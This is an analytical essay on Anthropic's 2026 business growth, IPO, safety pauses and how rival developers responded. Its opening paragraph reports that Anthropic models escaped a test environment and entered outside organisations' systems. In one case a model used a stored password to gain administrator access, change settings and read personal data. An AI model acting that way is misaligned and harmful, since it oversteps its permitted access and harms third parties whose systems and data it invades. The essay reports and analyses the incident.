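Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had got out of a test environment and into other organisations' computer systems. A mistake had left the environment connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early model used a stored password to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some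 of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

Separately, the company delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of its technology, including the model's weights (its parameters). Anthropic chose both measures, but with mixed motives. After its models had broken into other people's systems, carrying on unchanged would have been reckless, and legal risk alone might have led any company to stop. Protecting a model from theft matters to the public, because criminals or hostile governments could use a stolen copy without safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so part of this effort would make sense even without concern for outsiders.

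On 30 November, eleven days after the stock market listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November. No incident had forced the delay. It is unclear whether it extended the delay in the prospectus or came on top of it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of technical staff had already moved. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

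Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. He also announced a trial 14-day waiting period before the company uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. He called the resulting delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic was still releasing other models, and had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

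The only estimate of the training delay's effect is its length, at least six weeks. Amodei called that "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be half its lead. The delay will not affect sales until 2027 at the earliest, since a model due to start training in November would not have been on sale that month.

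Caution may already have contributed to the third quarter's slowdown if the earlier pause in reinforcement learning delayed Opus 5.5, whose release Mowshowitz expected to revive growth. But the pause followed a failure of Anthropic's own testing, so a more careful company might have avoided both the breach and the delay.

#### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At a valuation of about $1.3 trillion, the rise was worth well over $100 billion, far more than six weeks of the company's revenue. It is striking evidence that the market rewards restraint.

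The market's reaction to the essay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were volatile. The company had reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day and then lost about a third of it. Investors who reacted to the essay may have welcomed a lower risk of a serious accident, which would be a reward for caution. But they may instead have hoped that the legislation Amodei proposed would slow every developer and so protect the leaders' profits, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. A fairer test would look at how shares in several AI companies moved after many such announcements, but there have been too few.

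The announcement does not seem to have been a response to customer pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from people in AI safety, who had once been its closest allies. Amodei had reason to show them, and possible recruits, that the company was still willing to hold back after its listing.

### Whether Anthropic gave up revenue for its mission

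Mowshowitz disputed Amodei's claim that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He replied that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are hard to see from outside. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei did not say "always", but Mowshowitz gives the company less credit. The cases above vary in how well they support Amodei's claim.

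| Decision | Who decided | Estimated cost | Commercial reasons for the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first Claude private | Anthropic | Billions of dollars (Perrigo) | Few |
| Refusing two military uses | Anthropic refused, and the government set the penalty | $200 million contract, and billions in 2026 revenue (Rao) | Standing with staff and the public |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Anthropic | No figure | Scarce computing, fear of blame for attacks |
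| Switching off Fable 5 | US government | No figure | Compliance with the law |
| Pausing higher-risk training | Anthropic, after its models broke into outside systems | No figure | Fear of lawsuits and regulation |
| Starting the next model in January | Anthropic | At least six weeks (Amodei) | Protection of its technology |

The 2022 decision and the refusal of the Pentagon support Amodei best. In both, Anthropic knew it had an immediate commercial reason to do the opposite, and in the second it held its position after the government had made clear how severe the penalty would be. The restriction of Mythos Preview and the January start partly support him, and switching off Fable 5 does not. Two clear cases and a few mixed ones in six years are fewer than "many points" suggests, although the company may also have turned down sales it never made public.

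Some of Anthropic's other decisions fit the more critical half of Mowshowitz's reply. He praised its commitment to embedded evaluators but wrote that they had not received the full employee-like access it promised, because the company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic also weakened an earlier promise to pause development. In Mowshowitz's view, it used the prospectus to play down how much it was prepared to give up for safety, five weeks before Amodei stressed its sacrifices in the essay. A company addressing investors and a chief executive answering critics naturally emphasize different things, so neither document is a reliable guide to what Anthropic would do if restraint required much greater sacrifices.

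### Whether restraint was free, affordable or rewarded

Smith's list of customers who paused, reduced or abandoned deals is the least disputable evidence that restraint was costly, because the customers linked those particular decisions to the dispute. The 2022 delay probably cost Anthropic much more, though nobody can calculate the amount with confidence.

Anthropic could afford restraint largely because it was growing so fast for other reasons. The public-sector income that Ramasamy feared losing, more than $500 million a year, was about 11% of the company's 2025 revenue but less than 1% of a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The same loss would have been a much larger share of revenue for a developer with the same principles but slower growth. Most of Anthropic's growth came from selling tools for programmers, so it could afford to refuse the Pentagon mainly because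 Claude was good at writing code.

There is little evidence that restraint was rewarded. The rise in the share price has too many possible explanations to be attributed to restraint, and Amodei's evidence about recruits is anecdotal. These cases also don't show how much restraint Anthropic could exercise and still compete. Apart from the Pentagon refusal, which affected one part of the business, each instance of restraint lasted weeks or months, and the company remained among the leading developers throughout. It has not yet had to choose between keeping a safeguard and remaining a leading developer.

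## How rival developers responded to Anthropic's success

Anthropic's restraint protects few people if less careful developers take the sales it gives up, so its strategy needs rivals to change too. Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME in 2025 that the Responsible Scaling Policy had already pushed the industry in the right direction. In 2026 rivals moved quickly, and at some expense, to win Anthropic's customers, but the safety practices they adopted are mostly better explained by factors other than its sales.

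### The proposed mechanism

In his November essay, Amodei describes several ways a careful developer can influence others. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Competitive pressure comes mainly through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and at Amodei's request, those who chose it for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down why. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because candidates act separately and nobody directs the result.

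The pressure on a rival that loses recruits to Anthropic depends on how much those recruits are worth to it. As an invented example, suppose a rival loses ten researchers a year to Anthropic over one practice, and each would have been worth $5 million a year more than the person it hires instead. Copying the practice would then be worth up to $50 million a year to the rival. It would copy the practice if doing so cost $10 million a year but not if it cost $500 million, however much harm the practice would prevent. Candidates also have to know about the practice, so this pressure favours published policies over careful work that gets no publicity.

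Recruitment can pressure developers to protect third parties when sales don't, because safety researchers may care a great deal about harm to outsiders when choosing an employer.

Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that it can mislead rivals. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because the company values it, leading a rival to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. If so, the rival will gain few extra recruits by adopting the practice and may drop it. Amodei names no practice, company or date, so outsiders cannot check how often the mechanism has worked.

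One well-known departure suggests that Anthropic's influence on its rivals has limits. Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team to which the company had promised 20% of its computing power. He resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety, which was far less expensive than the promised computing power, but did not restore the team or the promise.

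### Safety frameworks after Anthropic's

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Four other large developers have since published documents that follow the same pattern, in which the developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and states which safeguards it will need.

| Developer | First framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Weeks before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain |
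| OpenAI | December 2023 (test version) | Weeks after the British summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before the next summit, in Seoul |
| Meta | February 2025 | Days before a deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The same deadline |

Anthropic's commercial success cannot have caused rivals to publish safety frameworks, although the order of publication fits imitation. Anthropic's revenue was too small to motivate OpenAI when it published its framework that December. Governments are a likelier cause. The British government asked developers to describe their safety policies before its summit, and in Seoul 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the following February. Anthropic may well have shaped what rivals wrote, because it gave them and the governments an example to work from. That influence would support Kaplan's claim, but it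 would not have depended on sales.

A safety framework hurts a developer commercially only when it stops a release, and developers have loosened the provisions that could stop one. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Race models predict such conditional promises, since each developer's caution depends on what it expects from the others. Anthropic later weakened its own promise to pause. xAI's draft framework applied only to future models, and the company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version, which it published that August.

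The frameworks therefore still exist, but without some of their most demanding terms. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, so their survival is also weaker evidence of voluntary imitation.

### OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Less than a day later Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, which was OpenAI's clearest imitation of an Anthropic safety practice. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

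On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR employee-level access to its models. The team's six members received company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing a pilot with METR and three other organisations that study AI models, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

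| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A narrow topic for each, such as one large training run |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No prior approval, with redactions in a few defined categories | Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

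Anthropic's terms in the table for staff come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Most of OpenAI's come from Mowshowitz's critique *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the assessors' announcements. He welcomed the pilot and its choice of partners, but wrote that the access was nothing like an employee's. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

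Other critics agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled auditors haggling with the company for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know how such access works in practice because they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

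OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The comparison with Anthropic is also a little unfair, because METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's most generous terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs its permission to publish. Some of OpenAI's agreements are closer to SecureBio's arrangement than to METR's.

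OpenAI's pilot is still much larger than what came before. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted two METR employees and one other researcher for six days, or about 18 person-days. For the pilot, Apollo is sending six people for four months.

Embedded evaluators can be a risk to developers because they see trade secrets and embarrassing failures. OpenAI's terms reduce that risk by limiting what assessors can see, and Anthropic has limited what they can publish. In a project separate from the embedded programme, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern,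 and a company guarding its lead would also want the redactions. Rivals and the public lose most, because they could otherwise have judged METR's conclusions for themselves.

#### Why OpenAI made the promise

Customer pressure does not explain OpenAI's pledge well, because its sales growth sped up after the Hugging Face attack. The attack explains more, but between July and early September it led to a short METR visit and a two-week pause in some training, without any commitment to resident evaluators. OpenAI made that commitment within hours of Anthropic's. Most likely, the attack made OpenAI receptive and Anthropic's example determined what it promised.

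The pilot OpenAI delivered owes more to politics. Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, a looser standard than employee-like access. In announcing the pilot, OpenAI linked it to the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, left out Altman's pledge. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, and that the company admitted this. OpenAI admitted much less, writing only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the accord.

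Nobody knows yet whether the practice will last. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement, which the two organisations plan to follow with a broader one of about eight weeks in early 2027.

### OpenAI's turn to coding and business customers

OpenAI's reasons for changing its business strategy are much clearer, because one of its executives explained them to staff. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. She said OpenAI could not let "side quests" distract it and had to "nail productivity", above all for businesses. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which projects to cut back.

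OpenAI acted within days. On 24 March it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, and drop its plan to add video generation to ChatGPT, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported. It also stopped trying to handle purchases for shoppers and went back to helping them browse. To spread its business products, it placed engineers with consulting firms and corporate clients.

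Anthropic's revenue was an important cause of this turn but probably not the only one. Sora had reached the top of Apple's App Store and then failed to keep its audience. The Decoder reported that an agent mode OpenAI launched in 2025 lost most of its users because they did not know what it was for. Current and former staff said computing power moved unpredictably between teams. These problems might have led OpenAI to narrow its range of products anyway. Its coding product, Codex, was also growing fast before the meeting, with weekly users up roughly fourfold since January to more than two million. Anthropic's success may mainly have settled an internal argument about where to put scarce computing power.

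None of Simo's reported remarks mention safety. She held up Anthropic as a company that had concentrated on programmers and businesses, and Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) called OpenAI's change of focus a sign of where the real money in AI is. Her remarks are leaked fragments of one meeting, so she may have said more. But if OpenAI's leaders had believed that Anthropic's caution was winning it customers, a meeting about how to win them back was the natural place to say so.

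Rivals that copy Anthropic's business could still spread the part of its safety work that business customers pay for. But agents that write software help developers build their next models faster, as METR found at Anthropic, so shifting computing from video to coding products may speed up the AI race as well as increase sales.

### Price competition

Rivals also competed on price. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported on 15 July that OpenAI was considering cutting the price of its flagship model by 75% to counter the gains of Claude and of cheap Chinese models. On 30 July, OpenAI instead cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80% and of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, and left the price of the flagship, Sol, unchanged, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*.

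The effect on customers depends on which models they compare. A job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million cost $40 on Terra before the cut and $32 after it. The same job cost $45 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model in CNA's comparison. On Luna, the cost fell from $16 to $3.20. The largest cut therefore came at the cheap end of the market, where Chinese developers compete hardest and Anthropic sells least.

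OpenAI attributed the cuts partly to efficiency, claiming that Sol had improved its software enough to lower deployment costs by 20% and generate tokens more than 15% faster, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. Even if the two gains multiply, the cost of a token falls by only about 30%. The rest of Luna's 80% cut must have come out of OpenAI's margin or from savings it did not describe. OpenAI also faced pressure to lower prices from customers who complained about their bills and from Microsoft, which had begun to advertise its own models as cheaper alternatives.

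Anthropic later joined the price war, cutting the price of Opus by 20% in September, Yeni Şafak reported. The same article cited figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, showing that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took almost two-thirds of the spending. Customers were sending simple work to cheap models and paying Anthropic for the rest, so the price war had hurt it less than the size of the price cuts would suggest.

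A price war can weaken the incentive that Klein and Leffler described, because a firm with a thin margin has less to lose by cutting corners. Safeguards also become relatively more expensive as prices fall. If screening for misuse cost a hypothetical 2 cents per million tokens, it would equal 2% of Luna's price before the cut ($1) and 10% of its price afterward (20 cents). Developers under this pressure have good reason to make classifiers cheaper, as Anthropic did, or to use weaker ones on their small models.

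### Altman on the race

Altman has publicly favoured caution while OpenAI has competed for customers. In September he wrote a series of posts arguing that no competitive pressure within the United States could justify recklessness, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. OpenAI had begun to prepare a safety case, a document explaining why it is safe to go ahead and what monitoring is needed, before any training run that it expected to raise a model's abilities substantially. Altman added that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting responsibly, but that pacing development did not mean stopping it.

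On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer at The New York Times' DealBook Summit asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. Altman said he did not know, and that he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," he added (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

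Critics of Anthropic can cite the remark as a rival's confirmation that the race is real, but it does not show that Anthropic's success caused the race, because Altman was talking about secrecy between developers. Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and competitors can learn little from OpenAI's restricted assessors or Anthropic's redacted report. Altman also had a commercial interest in raising doubts about a rival's safety on the eve of its share sale. That would make sense only if he expected investors to care, which is mild evidence that a reputation for safety has some market value.

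OpenAI also responded to Anthropic's listing by postponing its own. NPR reported that it had filed preliminary papers in June, but in September Altman said it would not list in 2026. He said this was because a private company is freer to make decisions that do not serve the business or its shareholders. Yeni Şafak gives a different reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both reasons may be true, but only Altman's relates to safety.

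### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that the details of Amodei's September proposals needed work but that the direction was right for a critical moment, according to ynet. But Outlook India concluded that DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown, since Google's leaders kept emphasising acceleration and staying at the frontier. Both reports could be right if Hassabis approved of common rules without offering to slow down alone. DeepMind has also started safety work that was not obviously prompted by Anthropic, such as a scheme in which evaluators test models without knowing which developer made them.

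Elon Musk replied to the same essay with "Dario is right" but committed xAI to nothing. The company had raised $20 billion to build computing capacity and develop AI faster. *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (2026), from the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, includes the company, under the name SpaceXAI, with Meta and OpenAI in its account of the summer's price war.

Meta and xAI have taken their main public safety steps when the rest of the industry did. They published frameworks as the Seoul deadline arrived and signed the White House accord alongside their competitors. These steps look like responses to governments bringing companies together, and would probably have happened whatever Anthropic earned. Mowshowitz doubts that such commitments constrain Meta and xAI much. He wrote that he did not know how to specify a risk report that either company would find hard to game if it chose to, and that Anthropic,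 OpenAI and Google could game one too.

### What would separate the two conclusions

Supporters of Anthropic can argue that its rise led rivals to value safety, citing the frameworks, OpenAI's same-day pledge and Amodei's account of recruits. Critics cite Simo's words to her staff, the closure of Sora and the fight over prices to argue that rivals learned how to make money. The critics have better evidence about the effect of Anthropic's revenue, since an OpenAI executive named Anthropic's commercial gains as a reason to change course. The supporters' evidence suggests that Anthropic does influence rivals on safety, but through its example and its standing with researchers and governments rather than its revenue, since it already had that influence in 2023, when it sold almost nothing.

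The revenue is still relevant to safety, because Anthropic could not have stayed at the frontier without customers, and a company with no frontier model would have had little to offer an embedded evaluator. But Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a developer that is not leading, and Mowshowitz concludes from this that Anthropic could apply much of the pressure on rivals from second place without pushing the frontier forward as hard.

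Companies' internal records could settle more of this than their public statements can. Developers usually ask candidates why they declined an offer. If a rival's records showed that many candidates cited a particular practice, and the rival adopted it soon afterwards with no new law or accident in between, that would be good evidence for Amodei's mechanism. Comparing practices that candidates often mention with those they never mention would help to rule out general trends. Sales records could similarly show how often lost clients gave the protection of outsiders as their reason. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's internal discussions public, though the state will look mainly for evidence that OpenAI put growth first.

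A rival that had learned to value safety would also adopt an expensive protection for third parties that neither its customers nor a government had demanded, and would keep it when a competitor did not. OpenAI will soon have a chance to do this, when Apollo's four-month pilot ends in the spring of 2027. If OpenAI then gives evaluators permanent access, including to internal messages and to staff it has not approved, without another accident or a new law prompting it, that will be a strong example of a rival copying an expensive practice from Anthropic.

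## How growth and the stock market listing bind Anthropic

By 2026 Anthropic was earning enough to refuse customers and delay models. Its critics argue that the same success has left it unable to slow down for long, because only further growth can provide the money it has promised to suppliers and lenders. Outsiders can check much of this argument against Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator.

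### What Anthropic owes for computing

Late in 2025 Anthropic was running out of computing power. Claude Code had become so popular that the company limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*. It then signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers, data-centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners. Its contract with Google, for example, requires it to pay the difference if it buys less than it promised, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The critics are right about the first step of their argument, since commercial success caused the shortage that led to the contracts.

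Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments differ because they count different things. Yeni Şafak's figure of at least $417 billion covers contracts signed since late 2025, and could nearly double if cancellable and planned deals were included. Anthropic blacked out its own total in its 26 October prospectus. MarketWatch, a financial news site, added up the separate deals and got a total of up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that on 10 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, at $900.9 billion.

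| Total | What it counts | Years of revenue at the first-half 2026 pace | Years of revenue at the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Contracts signed since late 2025 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch's upper estimate, including conditional deals | 24.8 | 11.9 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, 10 November | 27.7 | 13.3 |

The burden halves between the last two columns because annualized revenue in the third quarter was about twice the first-half pace. But these ratios exaggerate the difficulty because the payments run until 2045, so the yearly bill is more informative. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, while its computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about $39 billion. To keep computing at the third quarter's 58% of revenue, it would need about $122 billion in revenue over that year.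 That would require revenue to grow about 25% every quarter, which is roughly half the third quarter's rate but would still more than double sales in a year.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of the total announced on 2 November depended on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, or came with a right to end the contract. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027. It can cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, together worth at least $276 billion, only if the supplier seriously breaks the terms.

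One financing agreement gives Anthropic a direct incentive to grow. Anthropic may pay part of what it owes on equipment leased from the chip designer Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. If Anthropic held back a model out of caution and missed the conditions as a result, it would face higher borrowing costs as well as lower sales.

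### What would happen if growth stopped

If Anthropic's revenue and other costs stayed at the third quarter's level for a year while it paid the $70.7 billion due for computing, it would spend roughly $34 billion more than it took in. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in November it raised about $105 billion more for itself by selling shares. A year without growth would therefore use up about a seventh of its reserves. The listing has made a long pause easier to afford, in line with Amodei's argument that it put the company in a stronger financial position to do the right thing.

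Several years without growth would be much harder. About $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and on the same assumptions Anthropic would be short by about $290 billion by then, more than its reserves of roughly $237 billion. Leaving the SpaceX contract could close that gap, but roughly another $450 billion would fall due between 2031 and 2045. (These sums leave out interest and taxes.)

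Flat revenue is also an optimistic assumption for a company that stopped improving its models, since most of Anthropic's income comes from models less than six months old. Yeni Şafak cited an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. If Anthropic alone paused for a year, many customers could switch to cheaper models of similar quality. A pause by every developer would prevent this, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prefer the coordinated pacing that Amodei proposes.

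The contracts tie Anthropic to sales more firmly than to faster research. In the first half of 2026 it used at most 27% of its computing to serve paying customers and most of the rest for training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so research was the main cause of its operating loss. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. It could therefore slow its research, sell the freed capacity and make more money for a while, but only while its existing models remained good enough to sell. Anthropic has to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows whether those models will still be good enough.

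### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic listed among its main advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But it also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Both statements can be true, since the first can apply to safety work that improves the product and the second to restraint.

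Anthropic was less definite about whether safety is profitable. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, but said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems. Anthropic probably could not show how many sales its safety work had won, or it would have told investors. The same draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, which makes it hard to postpone any one of them.

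Anthropic also depends on AI to speed up its own research. According to Mowshowitz, it claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves its plan to have AI build better AI, which he calls "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. The plan is partly under way, since AI accounts for much of the doubling in Anthropic's development speed that METR found. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the day of the listing Amodei told CNBC that AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and use the rest of the gain to build the model well.

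Anthropic's commercial plan conflicts most directly with its safety concerns over the use of AI in research. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that AI-assisted research might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that a model helping to build its successor could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe caused by AI, a risk that investors accept by buying the shares but that falls mostly on other people.

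The warnings help safety in one way, by making it hard for shareholders who later object to a delayed model to claim they were misled. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that Anthropic had told shareholders its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this reduced the value of their shares.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's safety rules became less strict as its business grew. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it had a model at level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety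 Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not define level 4 in the detail Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its policy did state which abilities would put a model in level 4, but according to Obsolete, the policy still lacked the promised tests for early warning signs.

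Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much bigger change. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

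Anthropic's reason, according to eido-askayo, is that future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action by the industry. Fudenberg and Koh's race model gives this argument some support, since in their worked example slowing down benefits the leader only if its rival also slows down. If Anthropic stopped while equally capable rivals carried on, it would lose its customers and influence, and the world would still get the dangerous models at about the same time.

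The Transformer newsletter headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The new condition is likely to excuse Anthropic from pausing when a pause matters most, because developers are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, as one usually is at the frontier. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. OpenAI's framework already had a similar escape clause, so the two companies' promises now weaken each other. Anthropic withdrew its pledge after less than three years, when keeping it threatened to become expensive, which makes the pledge a poor example of the credible commitment that slows rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors.

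A week before the new version took effect, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, quoted Amodei as saying that the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values was "just incredible" and that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. This does not prove that revenue caused the change, because the argument about rivals would also apply to a developer with no shareholders. Anthropic has also delayed training since then without any promise requiring it to. But rivals cannot plan around a delay that depends on Amodei's judgement at the time, as they could around a fixed rule.

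### The listing and the staff's shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* put the company's value at that close at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting every share it has promised. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reported that the shares closed below the offer price on 24 November, at $81.91. They fell to $73.85 the next day and recovered to $106.45 by 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). More than half of that recovery came before the day Amodei announced the delay to the next model.

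Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold a further $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Several of these shareholders are also business partners that earn more when Anthropic buys more computing.

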